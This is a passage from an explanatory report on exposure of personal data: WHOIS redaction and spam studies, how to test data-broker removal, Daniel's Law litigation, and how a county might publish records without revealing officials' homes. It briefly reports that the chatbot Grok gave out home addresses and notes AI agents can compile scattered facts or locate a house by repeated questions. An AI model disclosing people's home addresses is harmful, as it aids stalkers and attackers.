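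Leontiadis and Christin ran a larger experiment for *Empirically Measuring WHOIS Misuse*. In 2012 they registered 400 domains with 16 registrars, giving each an invented owner with a unique name and email address, and monitored them for six months. Spam reached the listed email address at 70.5% of the domains. The researchers could trace marketing calls to the WHOIS directory for 5% of the domains, and the invented owners of four domains received unsolicited letters. The odds of email misuse were 2.3 times higher where nothing limited automated lookups.

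But 80% of the spam went to the 25 domains registered with a single company, whose terms mentioned using owners' details for marketing. The other 375 domains averaged about four spam emails each over the six months. Some of the spam may therefore have resulted from the company passing on owners' details, and limiting strangers' lookups wouldn't prevent that. The emails that carried malware didn't depend on the directory either, since all 76 sent in the first four months went to addresses that the researchers had never published.

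### What happened after 2018

In May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) came into force, and ICANN allowed domain registrars to withhold personal details from the WHOIS directory. According to Interisle's *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study*, contact details for 57% of domains with general endings such as .com were removed as a result. The share of owners whom the public could not identify, including those who used a service to hide their details, rose from 24% to 86.5%.

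Sattler (2025), in *Decoding GDPR’s Impact on WHOIS Data and Spam Emails*, tested whether hiding a domain owner's details reduces spam. He registered 66 domains, left the owner's details public for some and hid them for others, and monitored them for a year. The public domains received an average of 12.76 spam emails each and the hidden ones 0.12. Of the spam sent to public domains, 92% went to .com addresses, and .shop domains received none.

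The experiment is recent and the effect is large, but even the domains with public WHOIS data got only about one spam email a month. In comments on *Exploring the Impact of WHOIS Data Redaction on Unsolicited Emails* (2024), Sattler estimated that the domains cost well under 500 euros.

Hiding the details of honest domain owners also hid those of criminals. If someone registers a domain for a copy of the county's login page, an investigator can no longer simply look up the name and email address on the registration and search for other domains that use them. Criminals often gave false details, but even a false email address can link the fake sites registered with it.

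M3AAWG and APWG, two industry groups that fight online abuse, surveyed more than 270 investigators and other specialists for their *ICANN GDPR and WHOIS Users Survey* (2021). Respondents said that missing registration data impeded and delayed their work. They had a professional interest in open records, and the survey did not measure how many more victims the delays caused. Interisle estimates that registrars hid perhaps five times as much data as the law required, so some of the disruption was probably avoidable.

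Investigators can ask registrars for the hidden details, but they often fail to get them. During a two-year pilot of a central request service, ICANN received more than 3,700 requests. Registrars approved 26% and denied 55%, and most of the rest were partly approved or concerned data that was already public. Only 16% of the requests came from law enforcement, so many of the refusals may have been reasonable. Registrars took part voluntarily, and Murphy (2025) reports in *Huge registrars flee from RDRS* that ten left in June 2025.

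### How far these results apply to AI-assisted spear phishing

These experiments show that criminals use public contact details, and that removing a detail can reduce unwanted messages even after someone has copied it. This applies best to the clerk's mobile number. Like the test addresses, it is a means of contact, and a spammer who loses it has little reason to look for it again.

Hiding the county clerk's address usually stops spam, because a spammer needs an address and doesn't care whose it is. Hiding one of her other facts is less of an obstacle to someone who wants to deceive her, because that person chooses her for her job and then looks for any information that will help.

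The experiments also tested completely removing a fact that existed in only one place. Data brokers' listings usually exist in many copies, and removal services clear only some of them. Removing one of several copies would probably reduce spam much less than the 78% to 85% that the digital-rights group measured.

Leontiadis and Christin suggest that limits on automated lookups worked because each record was worth so little that slightly more effort made collecting it unprofitable. That was true of spam, but by the earlier estimates for automated spear phishing, an attacker could still profit if research cost ten times as much.

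The researchers counted messages rather than victims. Most spam deceives nobody, so an 80% fall in spam could prevent almost no losses if the remaining 20% included the convincing messages.

### What removal services can truthfully claim

Consumer Reports and He and colleagues tested data-broker removal by counting listings, and California counts deletions. None of them measured scams, account takeovers or harassment, and neither test included a group of people whose records stayed online.

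A removal service could survey its customers about scams, but the results would be easy to misread. If one person in ten falls for a scam each year, and half of the service's customers join because they have just been scammed, then 55% of customers will have been victims in the year before joining and 10% in the year after. The service could truthfully advertise an 82% fall even if it had no effect.

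Comparing a privacy service's customers with the general public is also unreliable, because people who pay for privacy may be more careful with suspicious messages or may have a stalker. A company's figure is informative only if it compares customers with similar people who did not get the service over the same period. The surest way to get similar groups is to choose at random who receives the service.

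### A trial that counts victims

A randomised trial has to be large because most people don't fall for a scam in any given year. If a share *p*₁ of people become victims without removal and *p*₂ with it, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The trial should have a 5% chance of finding a difference if removal does nothing (5% significance) and an 80% chance of finding one if removal works as well as assumed (80% power).

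| Victims per year without removal | Victims per year with removal | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |

A fall from 10% to 8% is probably close to the best that removal could achieve against fraud. The clicks at TU Braunschweig suggest that perfect removal would prevent 44% of the cases in which victims fell for messages that used facts about them. If those were half of all cases, it would prevent about 22% of the total. Actual services remove far less, so the true effect may be closer to the third row or smaller. The last row is more relevant to harassment, which affects fewer people but might fall by more with removal.

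The trial could work as follows:

1. **Recruit 6,400 adults.** Before anything else happens, record what people-search sites show about each person and whether they lost money to a scam in the past year.
2. **Assign them at random.** Half get removal at once, and the other half get it free after a year. Couples go into the same group, because one partner's listing can expose the other.
3. **Check the sites every month.** If few listings disappear, a result of "no effect" would reflect poor removal and reveal little about what thorough removal can do.
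4. **Record what happens to people.** This means losses, account takeovers and harassment, as well as every deceptive call, text or email that contained a true personal detail.
5. **Compare the groups as assigned.** People who never finish signing up stay in the removal group, since leaving them out would make that group more diligent than the other.

If a fifth of the removal group never complete the process, the last step shrinks the measured difference from 2 percentage points to 1.6, and each group then needs about 5,100 people. Removal for one group would cost about $100,000 at EasyOptOuts' price of $20 a year, and regular surveys would probably cost more.

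Participants would know which group they were in, so those who felt protected might report fewer suspicious calls or become less careful. Bank records of fraud and email providers' logs of account takeovers would be more reliable than memory, for participants who agreed to share them.

The trial would measure the benefit to the person whose records are removed. Some attackers might target someone outside the trial instead, so measuring the effect on the public would require assigning whole towns rather than individuals.

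### Using California's sign-ups

DROP might provide a cheaper answer, since so many people have already signed up. But comparing their fraud complaints with other Californians' would be misleading for the same reason as the figures on two-factor login. Cautious people signing up would make deletion look effective even if it did nothing, while people signing up because a scammer had already found them would make it look useless even if it helped.

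A better comparison uses the dates when people joined DROP. Brokers began processing requests in August 2026, and by November they should have processed nearly all of those from people who joined between January and July. People who join in the second half of 2027 will still have all their records on sale until then. Researchers could compare the two groups between November 2026 and June 2027, when only the first has had its records deleted. Both groups consist of people who chose to use DROP.

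The groups might still differ, so researchers would also need their complaint rates from before August 2026. Suppose 1.2% of the early group and 1.0% of the later group complained over an equivalent earlier period, and the rates afterwards were 0.9% and 1.0%. The early group's rate fell by 0.3 percentage points while the later group's stayed the same, so deletion's estimated effect is a 0.3-point reduction. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without deletion.

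Fraud complaints are rare, but DROP has enough users for a study of complaint rates. The FTC's 3 million reports for 2025 equal less than 1% of the US population of about 340 million. Detecting a fall of one fifth from that level would take about 39,000 people in each group over a full year, and more over a shorter period. In principle, the state could match complaints to users without revealing names by turning complainants' email addresses into the same scrambled codes that DROP uses, though the law might not allow that use of the data.

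The timing method has a serious flaw if being scammed prompts people to sign up. Someone who loses money in May 2027 and joins DROP in July would count as a victim in the group that still had its records online. Deletion would then look effective because scams had led victims to join the comparison group. Researchers could ask new users why they joined and exclude those who had just been scammed, but this would remove real victims from only one group and could bias the result the other way.

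The state could solve this by writing to a random sample of residents about DROP and comparing everyone who got a letter with everyone who did not, whether or not they signed up. If the letter persuaded one person in ten to sign up, and deletion cut those people's yearly risk from 10% to 8%, the average risk across everyone invited would fall only from 10% to 9.8%. Detecting that would take about 350,000 people in each group, far too many to survey. If the invitation came with personal help, at a library for example, and half of those invited signed up as a result, 13,500 in each group would be enough.

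## Hiding officials' personal details and keeping government open

In July 2020, a lawyer with a grievance went to the New Jersey home of Esther Salas, a federal judge, to kill her. He killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and critically wounded her husband. He had researched her address online, according to an order from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey (*Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC*, 2025). Smalley (2026) reports in *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure of public officials’ personal* that he used people-search sites.

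On 14 June 2025, Vance Boelter dressed as a police officer and drove to the homes of four Minnesota politicians. At the first, he knocked and said he was from the police. State senator John Hoffman and his wife, Yvette, opened the door, saw Boelter's mask and tried to close it. He shot them both, but they survived. He reached nobody at the next two homes. At the fourth, he killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the state's House of Representatives, and her husband, Mark. The Justice Department's *After Two-Day Manhunt, Suspect Charged with Shooting Two Minnesota Lawmakers* (2025) describes the attacks, and its *Boelter Pleaded Guilty for His Role in the Stalking and Murder* records that he admitted all the federal charges in June 2026.

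Officers found notebooks in his car that named more than 45 state and federal officials and often gave their home addresses. One notebook listed 11 people-search sites. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes another line from the notes: "Most property records in America are public."

The list does not prove that he found the addresses on those sites. 404 Media's *The People Search Sites in the Suspected Minnesota Killer's Notebook* notes that Hortman's address was on her own campaign website, and The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that it was unclear whether he had used the sites or official pages. If all 11 sites listed Hortman, opting out would probably have left her address on at least one of them, and even if every site had removed it, it would still have been on the campaign website. After the shootings, North Dakota officials removed home addresses from legislators' biography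 pages, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

Boelter's uniform was itself a pretext, and the only personal fact he needed for it was where his victims lived.

### Whom the laws protect

New Jersey passed Daniel's Law, named after Salas's son, in November 2020. It covers current and former judges, prosecutors, police officers and child-protection investigators, along with immediate family who live with them. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025) sets out the procedure:

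1. A covered person, or someone authorised to act for them, sends a written notice to a company or individual who is disclosing their home address or unpublished home phone number.
2. The recipient has ten business days to stop. Anyone who has not received a notice owes nothing.
3. If the recipient carries on, the covered person can sue. The court must award at least $1,000 per violation and reasonable legal fees, and it adds punitive damages for wilful or reckless conduct.
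4. After a notice, it is a crime to publish the address in order to expose someone to harassment or harm, or in reckless disregard of that risk.

A company can break the law by keeping an official's address in a searchable database, even if nobody looks it up. Under separate rules for public records, a state office has to approve each request to remove an address, and land titles, candidates' records and some voting records are exempt. A deed can therefore stay public while a company that copied the address from it has to take the address down.

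Congress passed a federal counterpart, the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act, in 2022. More than a dozen other states have similar laws, according to Smalley, though West Virginia's is no longer in force.

| Law | Who is covered | What has to go | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, 2020 | Judges, prosecutors, police, child-protection investigators, and family at home | Home address, unpublished home phone number | Ten business days after notice | At least $1,000 per violation, legal fees, and criminal charges in the worst cases |
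| Federal, 2022 | Federal judges and family at home | Home address, personal phone number and email, and other identifiers | 72 hours after a written request, and data brokers may not knowingly sell the data at all | A court order and legal costs, then damages for wilfully breaking the order |
| West Virginia, 2021 (struck down) | Judges, prosecutors, public defenders and police | Home address, unpublished home or personal phone number | None, because officials could sue without giving notice | Up to $1,000 per violation, and punitive damages |

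None of these laws covers the clerk or legislators like Hortman and Hoffman. Some states have extended similar protection to election officials, as Colorado did in 2022, so a county clerk who runs elections may qualify there. A clerk who only keeps land and marriage records probably has to rely on the same opt-outs as everyone else.

New Jersey is still adding to its rules. A new data broker law took effect in June 2026, including a ban on some sales of sensitive data, but regulators will not require brokers to register until spring, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*. *The Price of Fear* (Devine, 2026), a newspaper column opposing Daniel's Law, reports that two state senators want to extend that law to judges and police officers from other states.

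US senator Ron Wyden wants protection for everybody. In a statement quoted by 404 Media after the Minnesota shootings, he said that every American's safety was at risk until Congress cracked down on data brokers. California's deletion platform comes closest to protecting everybody, but brokers can take up to 90 days to process a request made through it, compared with 72 hours under the federal act.

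#### What is known about compliance

There appear to be no official figures on how many companies obey these laws, and the available evidence comes from lawsuits. Atlas Data Privacy, a company that helps covered people send notices, has about 19,000 subscribers in New Jersey. They pay a fee and sign over their right to sue, and Atlas shares any damages with them. Atlas has sued dozens of companies that it says ignored the notices, including people-search sites, the property site Zillow and the legal publisher Thomson Reuters.

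If one company ignored notices from all 19,000 subscribers, it would owe at least $19 million. Penalties that large should make companies take notices seriously. They also give Atlas a reason to prefer missed deadlines to prompt removals, so its complaints are not an unbiased measure of how well companies comply.

Several police and prison officers have joined the lawsuits in their own names. They allege that people stalked or threatened them or their families, and that in at least two cases the culprit found the address through a data broker. The federal trial judge in New Jersey referred to an "ever increasing number" of threats against judges, prosecutors and police. But this increase does not show that the laws are failing, because a person can threaten a judge by email without knowing where she lives. A better test would compare how often strangers turn up at the homes of covered officials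 with how often they turn up at the homes of similar officials in states without such a law. No one appears to have published that comparison.

### The case against Daniel's Law

In the Atlas litigation, the companies accept that protecting officials is a compelling aim, but argue that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

Their first argument is that the law restricts speech because of its content, since it applies only to certain facts about certain people. US courts usually uphold such a restriction only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Their second argument is that the law punishes companies that are not at fault. A company that misses the deadline by honest mistake still owes damages, so it may remove information the law does not cover as a precaution.

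In the state's brief, the New Jersey Attorney General (2025) replies that privacy laws have long existed alongside the First Amendment and that most uses of Daniel's Law affect only commercial speech. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, also urged the Third Circuit to uphold the law. The court thought the law might discourage little lawful speech, because a company can easily tell whether a record contains a named person's home address, but it also thought ten business days might be too short to process a request.

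The trial judge upheld the law in 2024 by interpreting it to require negligence, so that a company would owe damages only if it had been careless. Otherwise, he reasoned, a company could owe damages even if it missed the deadline because of a natural disaster. The Third Circuit was unsure whether New Jersey's courts would agree, so it asked the state's highest court.

On 12 August 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously held in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2026) that a company can owe damages without any fault. The legislature had required reckless or wilful conduct for punitive damages but not for ordinary damages, and in 2022 it had deleted wording about what a reasonable person would believe. The court left the First Amendment question to the Third Circuit.

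First Amendment experts think that answer probably dooms the law, according to Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*. The appeal was still pending on 18 September, when the Third Circuit refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the lawsuits (Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the appeal since.

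West Virginia's law was the first to be struck down. On 27 October 2026, the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for that region, ruled that it restricted speech based on content and made data brokers liable in too many circumstances. Officials could sue without first asking a company to remove anything, and the law did not require the company to know that it was doing wrong. New Jersey's best argument against a similar ruling is that its law requires notice. However, its law also does not require a company to know that it was doing wrong, so a company that gets a notice and accidentally misses the deadline still has to pay.

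In April 2026, a federal court rejected another challenge to New Jersey's law, upholding it as applied to Sterling Data, a fundraising company that works for Democratic campaigns, even though the law affected political speech (Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026)).

If the Third Circuit strikes the law down, New Jersey could restore the negligence requirement and pass it again. That would weaken the protection only slightly, since a company that ignores a clear notice for ten business days will usually have been careless. The federal act also has an exception for news and commentary, which New Jersey's law lacks, and a journalist's lawsuit shows why that exception matters.

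### The police director who lived two hours away

Charles Kratovil edits New Brunswick Today, a local news site in New Jersey. In 2023, he heard that the city's police director, Anthony Caputo, lived in Cape May, a two-hour drive away. Kratovil asked the county elections office there for Caputo's voter record, and it sent a copy with the street address blacked out. After he told the office that Caputo had no right to privacy in the address, it sent the full record. The city later called the release an error.

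At a council meeting in May, Kratovil named the street and handed council members copies of the record. Caputo then sent him a notice under Daniel's Law. Kratovil was preparing a story on whether the director lived too far away to do his job, and he sued for the right to publish the full address without penalty. Nobody took legal action against him.

Kratovil lost in three courts. In June 2025, the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed that the address was accurate, that he had obtained it lawfully and that it related to a matter of public concern. But it held that protecting officials from attack was an interest of the highest order and that the law was narrow enough, because it covers only a few groups of officials and two kinds of information and applies only after a notice. The court interpreted "address" to mean the street address, so Kratovil was free to write that Caputo lived in Cape May.

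The name of the town was nearly enough for this story, because readers can work out the two-hour drive from it without the house number. Even the first copy of the record, which had the address blacked out, gave Kratovil the fact he needed.

A full address would still have helped readers check the claim. Caputo said he also rented homes near work and stayed there on weekdays, and to test that, a reporter would have to knock on doors and talk to neighbours. The law let Kratovil do this, because it restricts disclosing an address but not knowing it. But he could have done it only because the elections office sent him the full record.

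The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP), which gives journalists legal help, argued that editors should decide which details belong in a story. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, said that the government has the burden of protecting private information, and that if officials release an address, courts should presume that publishing it serves the public. Police unions replied that the exact address was of no public concern. The prosecutors' association stressed the danger from violent offenders. Judges' safety also matters to people with cases in court, who need a judge who is not afraid of the other side.

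Kratovil suggested three ways to narrow the law: training and auditing the officials who release records, adding the federal exception for news, and replacing criminal penalties with fines. The court rejected all three. It saw no evidence that better training would have prevented the error, and it thought a news exception would leave officials exposed, since an address is as dangerous in a news story as on a data broker's site.

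That objection has some merit. The federal exception protects an address that is "relevant to and displayed as part of" a news story or other speech on a public matter. An angry blogger could put a judge's address in a post about one of her rulings and call it commentary. A court could decide the address was irrelevant to the ruling, but by then thousands of people might have seen it. But without the exception, a reporter whose story depends on the house risks a lawsuit. RCFP's *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation* (2026) makes this argument against West Virginia's law, which could have discouraged reporters even where the information was central to holding an official to account.

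The ACLU of New Jersey, whose lawyers represented Kratovil, accepts the purpose of Daniel's Law but says that free speech limits it.

### Why the public wants to know

Residents, reporters and researchers use officials' names, pay, property and residence to check for several kinds of wrongdoing.

In 2005, the reporter Marcus Stern found that a defence contractor had bought the California house of Randy Cunningham, a member of Congress, and resold it for $700,000 less. Cunningham later admitted taking $2.4 million in bribes. Devine argues that openness in property records was the first thing lost to Daniel's Law. The law's exception for land titles only partly addresses this, because reporters often search copies compiled by companies, and several of those companies are now being sued under the law.

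In 2010, the Los Angeles Times revealed that Bell, a small city in California, was paying its city manager nearly $800,000 a year. Publishing salaries by job title instead of by name would also have exposed this, but it would not show whether a manager had hired relatives.

**Residence.** Many elected officials have to live in the area they represent, and voters need some way to check that they do.

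Private citizens also look people up to protect themselves. Prosecutors charged a Minnesota man with threatening to murder a federal judge. According to the Justice Department, staff at a church he had been attending searched for him online after he told members he planned to come to a family picnic and a blessing of children.

Only the first and third of these uses involve where an official lives, and they rarely require readers to see the current street address. A county can therefore hide her home address with little loss of openness. Most of the facts that would help someone deceive her at work have to stay public, because residents need them to know who is responsible for what.

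#### Withheld names

Some governments withhold officials' names as well as their addresses. In 2012, a US appeals court let the federal personnel office withhold the names and workplaces of staff in sensitive agencies and jobs. Two researchers who study how the government uses its staff had asked for this information. The main argument for withholding it was the risk of harassment or attack. But without names, outsiders can't follow a person's career, for example from a regulator to a company it regulates.

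A sharper dispute arose in 2025 over the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk. Wired, a technology magazine, named several young engineers on the team, and Musk told someone who had posted names online that this was a crime. The engineers had gained access to important government systems. That is a strong reason to publish their names but no reason to publish their home addresses, though arguments about doxxing often treat the two as the same thing.

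Police unions in New Jersey defended Daniel's Law, but unions representing federal workers once asked the government for those workers' home addresses so they could write to them. In 1994, the US Supreme Court ruled against these unions because the addresses would reveal almost nothing about what the government was doing. A union can reach workers without having their home addresses, for example if the employer forwards its letters.

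#### Masked officers

In 2025, federal immigration officers in the United States began widely wearing masks during arrests. The government says that people have published officers' identities and threatened their families. Critics reply that people can't complain about an officer they can't identify. California passed laws that year to restrict masks and require visible identification, and the federal government challenged them in court.

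Masks also help impostors. The Hoffmans became alarmed when they saw that the "officer" at their door was masked. Where real officers routinely wear masks, a mask is no longer a sign that an officer may be fake.

A large badge number would meet most of both sides' concerns. A member of the public could write it down and use it in a complaint, and the agency would know whose it was, but a stranger could not use it to find the official on a people-search site. This works only if the agency investigates complaints honestly, since outsiders would depend on the agency to link the number to a person. An independent body could hold a second copy of the list matching numbers to names.

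### Practical obscurity

For most of the twentieth century, many facts were legally public but hard to find. The US Supreme Court called this "practical obscurity" in a 1989 case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*.

A journalist and the committee had asked for the FBI's criminal-history record on Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt member of Congress. The FBI refused to release its compiled record, and the court unanimously upheld the refusal, even though each arrest or conviction in such a record might be public at some courthouse.

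The court found that people keep a privacy interest in scattered public facts about themselves, because searching courthouses and police stations across the country is very different from reading one summary. On the public benefit of disclosure, it reasoned that the freedom of information law exists to show what the government does, and a private citizen's criminal record reveals little about that.

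Critics could fairly reply that the record might have helped explain how a company got public contracts. Compiled records are most useful to people who investigate such cases.

The ruling depends on someone compiling the facts in advance, as the FBI had done, so that a court can order the compiler to keep the file closed. A language model agent can collect the scattered facts when a user asks for them, so nobody needs to keep a file. Restricting central databases therefore protects people less than it did in 1989.

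Automated research helps watchdogs as well as attackers. Suppose a local reporter wants to know whether any of 500 officials own land beside a planned road. At half an hour each, checking the property records would take 250 hours, which few local newspapers could spare. If automated research costs 3 cents a person, as it did in the phishing test at TU Braunschweig, the search would cost $15. The reporter would then have to check the matches by hand. If there were 25 and each took an hour, the whole project would take about three working days.

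An angry visitor looks for only one person, so the same agent saves him half an hour. That makes little difference to a determined attacker. Salas's attacker was willing to do the research himself, and practical obscurity did not stop him. Faster search matters more for someone who would have given up after ten minutes, or who acts in the first hour of his anger and asks a chatbot that gives out addresses, as Grok did.

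The reporter needs to compare many officials but doesn't need their street addresses if she can tell which land is near the road, whereas the visitor needs only one street address. A county can use this difference when it decides what to publish.

### Designs for the clerk's county

The county has more freedom to restrict its own records than a legislature has to restrict other people's speech. In the decisions Kratovil relied on, the US Supreme Court protected newspapers that published lawfully obtained facts, but noted that governments can guard sensitive information while they still hold it. By keeping addresses offline, the county can avoid having to punish people for repeating them.

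| Design | Deception of the clerk at work | Danger at her home | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything, including her home | No protection | No protection | Complete |
| Publish her post, decisions, pay and office contact, but not her home | Little change, since an attacker still has the most useful facts | The county stops being a source, but other copies remain | Most checks survive, except those on property and residence |
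| Give the address only to verified people and log each request | Little change | Slows a visitor and leaves a trace | Reporters keep access, but may fear that officials are watching |
| Publish after a delay | Hides when she is away | Hides her movements, but not a home she still lives in | Complete but late |
| Confirm that she lives in the county without giving the address | Little change | Strong, if the questions are fixed | Settles most questions about residence, but not about property |

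#### Publishing the job and not the home

Hiding officials' personal details is the natural starting point, and many counties already leave them off their staff pages. But anyone may still be able to search the land register for a clerk's name and find her deed.

Hiding only officials' deeds would make their homes easier to pick out. Suppose the county has 40,000 homes and removes 60 officials from its online register. Anyone who kept last year's copy could compare it with this year's and get a list of those officials' addresses. It would be safer to remove name search from the public website for everyone. Buyers and neighbours could still search by address, and people who need to search by name, such as lawyers checking a title, could apply for access. This would also protect residents who are hiding from a violent partner and have not joined an address-confidentiality programme.

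The county would still need to support the kind of search that exposed Cunningham. It could publish the buyer's and seller's names, the price, the town and a random code that stays with the house from one sale to the next. A reporter could then see that a contractor had bought a politician's house and lost $700,000 reselling it, without seeing the street. The code would have to differ from the parcel number on tax maps, or anyone could use it to look up the location.

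The county would still publish the names of people who hold public power, such as the clerk and any deputy who signs for her when she is away. It can list other staff by role and give their names on request. Where the deputy's name stays public, the county has to rely on call-backs to catch fake emails sent in that name.

#### Verified and logged access

Anyone searching the register by name would show identification and give a reason, and the county would keep a record. Under US freedom of information law, a requester's identity and purpose generally don't matter, as the court confirmed in the 1989 case, so this design usually needs a separate law.

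A 1994 US law that limits who can get drivers' records, and for what purposes, is a precedent for restricting personal information. Congress passed it in response to a 1989 case in which a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at her home after a private investigator got her address from California's motor-vehicle department. Licensed investigators can still get the records for permitted uses, so someone with a plausible story may be able to hire one. Verified access is also open to social engineering, because the person handling the request has to decide whether to believe the reason given.

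Logs do little to deter someone like Boelter, who must have expected the police to identify him. They are more useful for warning officials. If a man who has just lost a dispute over a deed asks for the clerk's address, the county can call her before he arrives.

A police director could also learn from the same log that a reporter has been researching his house. An office that the protected officials don't control should therefore keep the log. It should contact an official only when a request coincides with a threat, and open the rest of the log only by court order.

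#### Delay

Delaying publication works well for information that is useful to criminals only for a short time. For example, a county can publish its clerk's travel expenses after the trip, when a criminal can no longer use her absence to impersonate her or rush her deputy into a payment. Residents lose little, because they can judge the spending just as well a month later.

Her address stays current while she lives there, so the county would have to wait until she moves to release the full deed. Cunningham had already sold his house when Stern wrote about it, so this rule would not have blocked the story. But an official who stayed in one house for 30 years could hide a suspicious purchase for that long, unless the price and the parties were public from the start.

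#### Confirming residence without the address

An elections office could check where an official lives and publish only what voters need to know, such as "lives in the county" or the name of the town. Kratovil could have written his story with that information.

The office must decide in advance which questions it will answer. If it answered yes or no to any question about location, a stranger could ask whether the clerk lives in the northern half of the county, then whether she lives in the western half of that area, and so on. Each answer would halve the number of possible homes, so 16 questions could pick out one house among 40,000, and an AI agent could ask them in a minute. Naming a small town can also reveal too much, so for a village with 30 houses the office should name the county instead.

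A one-word answer can leave out important details. Caputo's voter record listed Cape May, but he said he spent most of the week near New Brunswick. An official answer of "Cape May" would have been true, but misleading if his account was right. The office could publish a short statement from the official beside its answer, and reporters could investigate that statement.

Voters also have to trust an answer they can't check. An outside auditor could inspect the evidence for a random sample of officials each year. If the auditor checked 20 of 200 officials, they would have a 10% chance of catching any one false answer, so the office would also need to investigate specific complaints. Someone who shows good reason to doubt an answer could ask a court to review the address in private.

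The county clerk should not run any of these systems alone. She keeps the land records, so she would be deciding whether the public can see her own deed. New Jersey avoids this conflict by having a state office approve each removal. A county elsewhere could give the decision to a judge or a neighbouring county's clerk.
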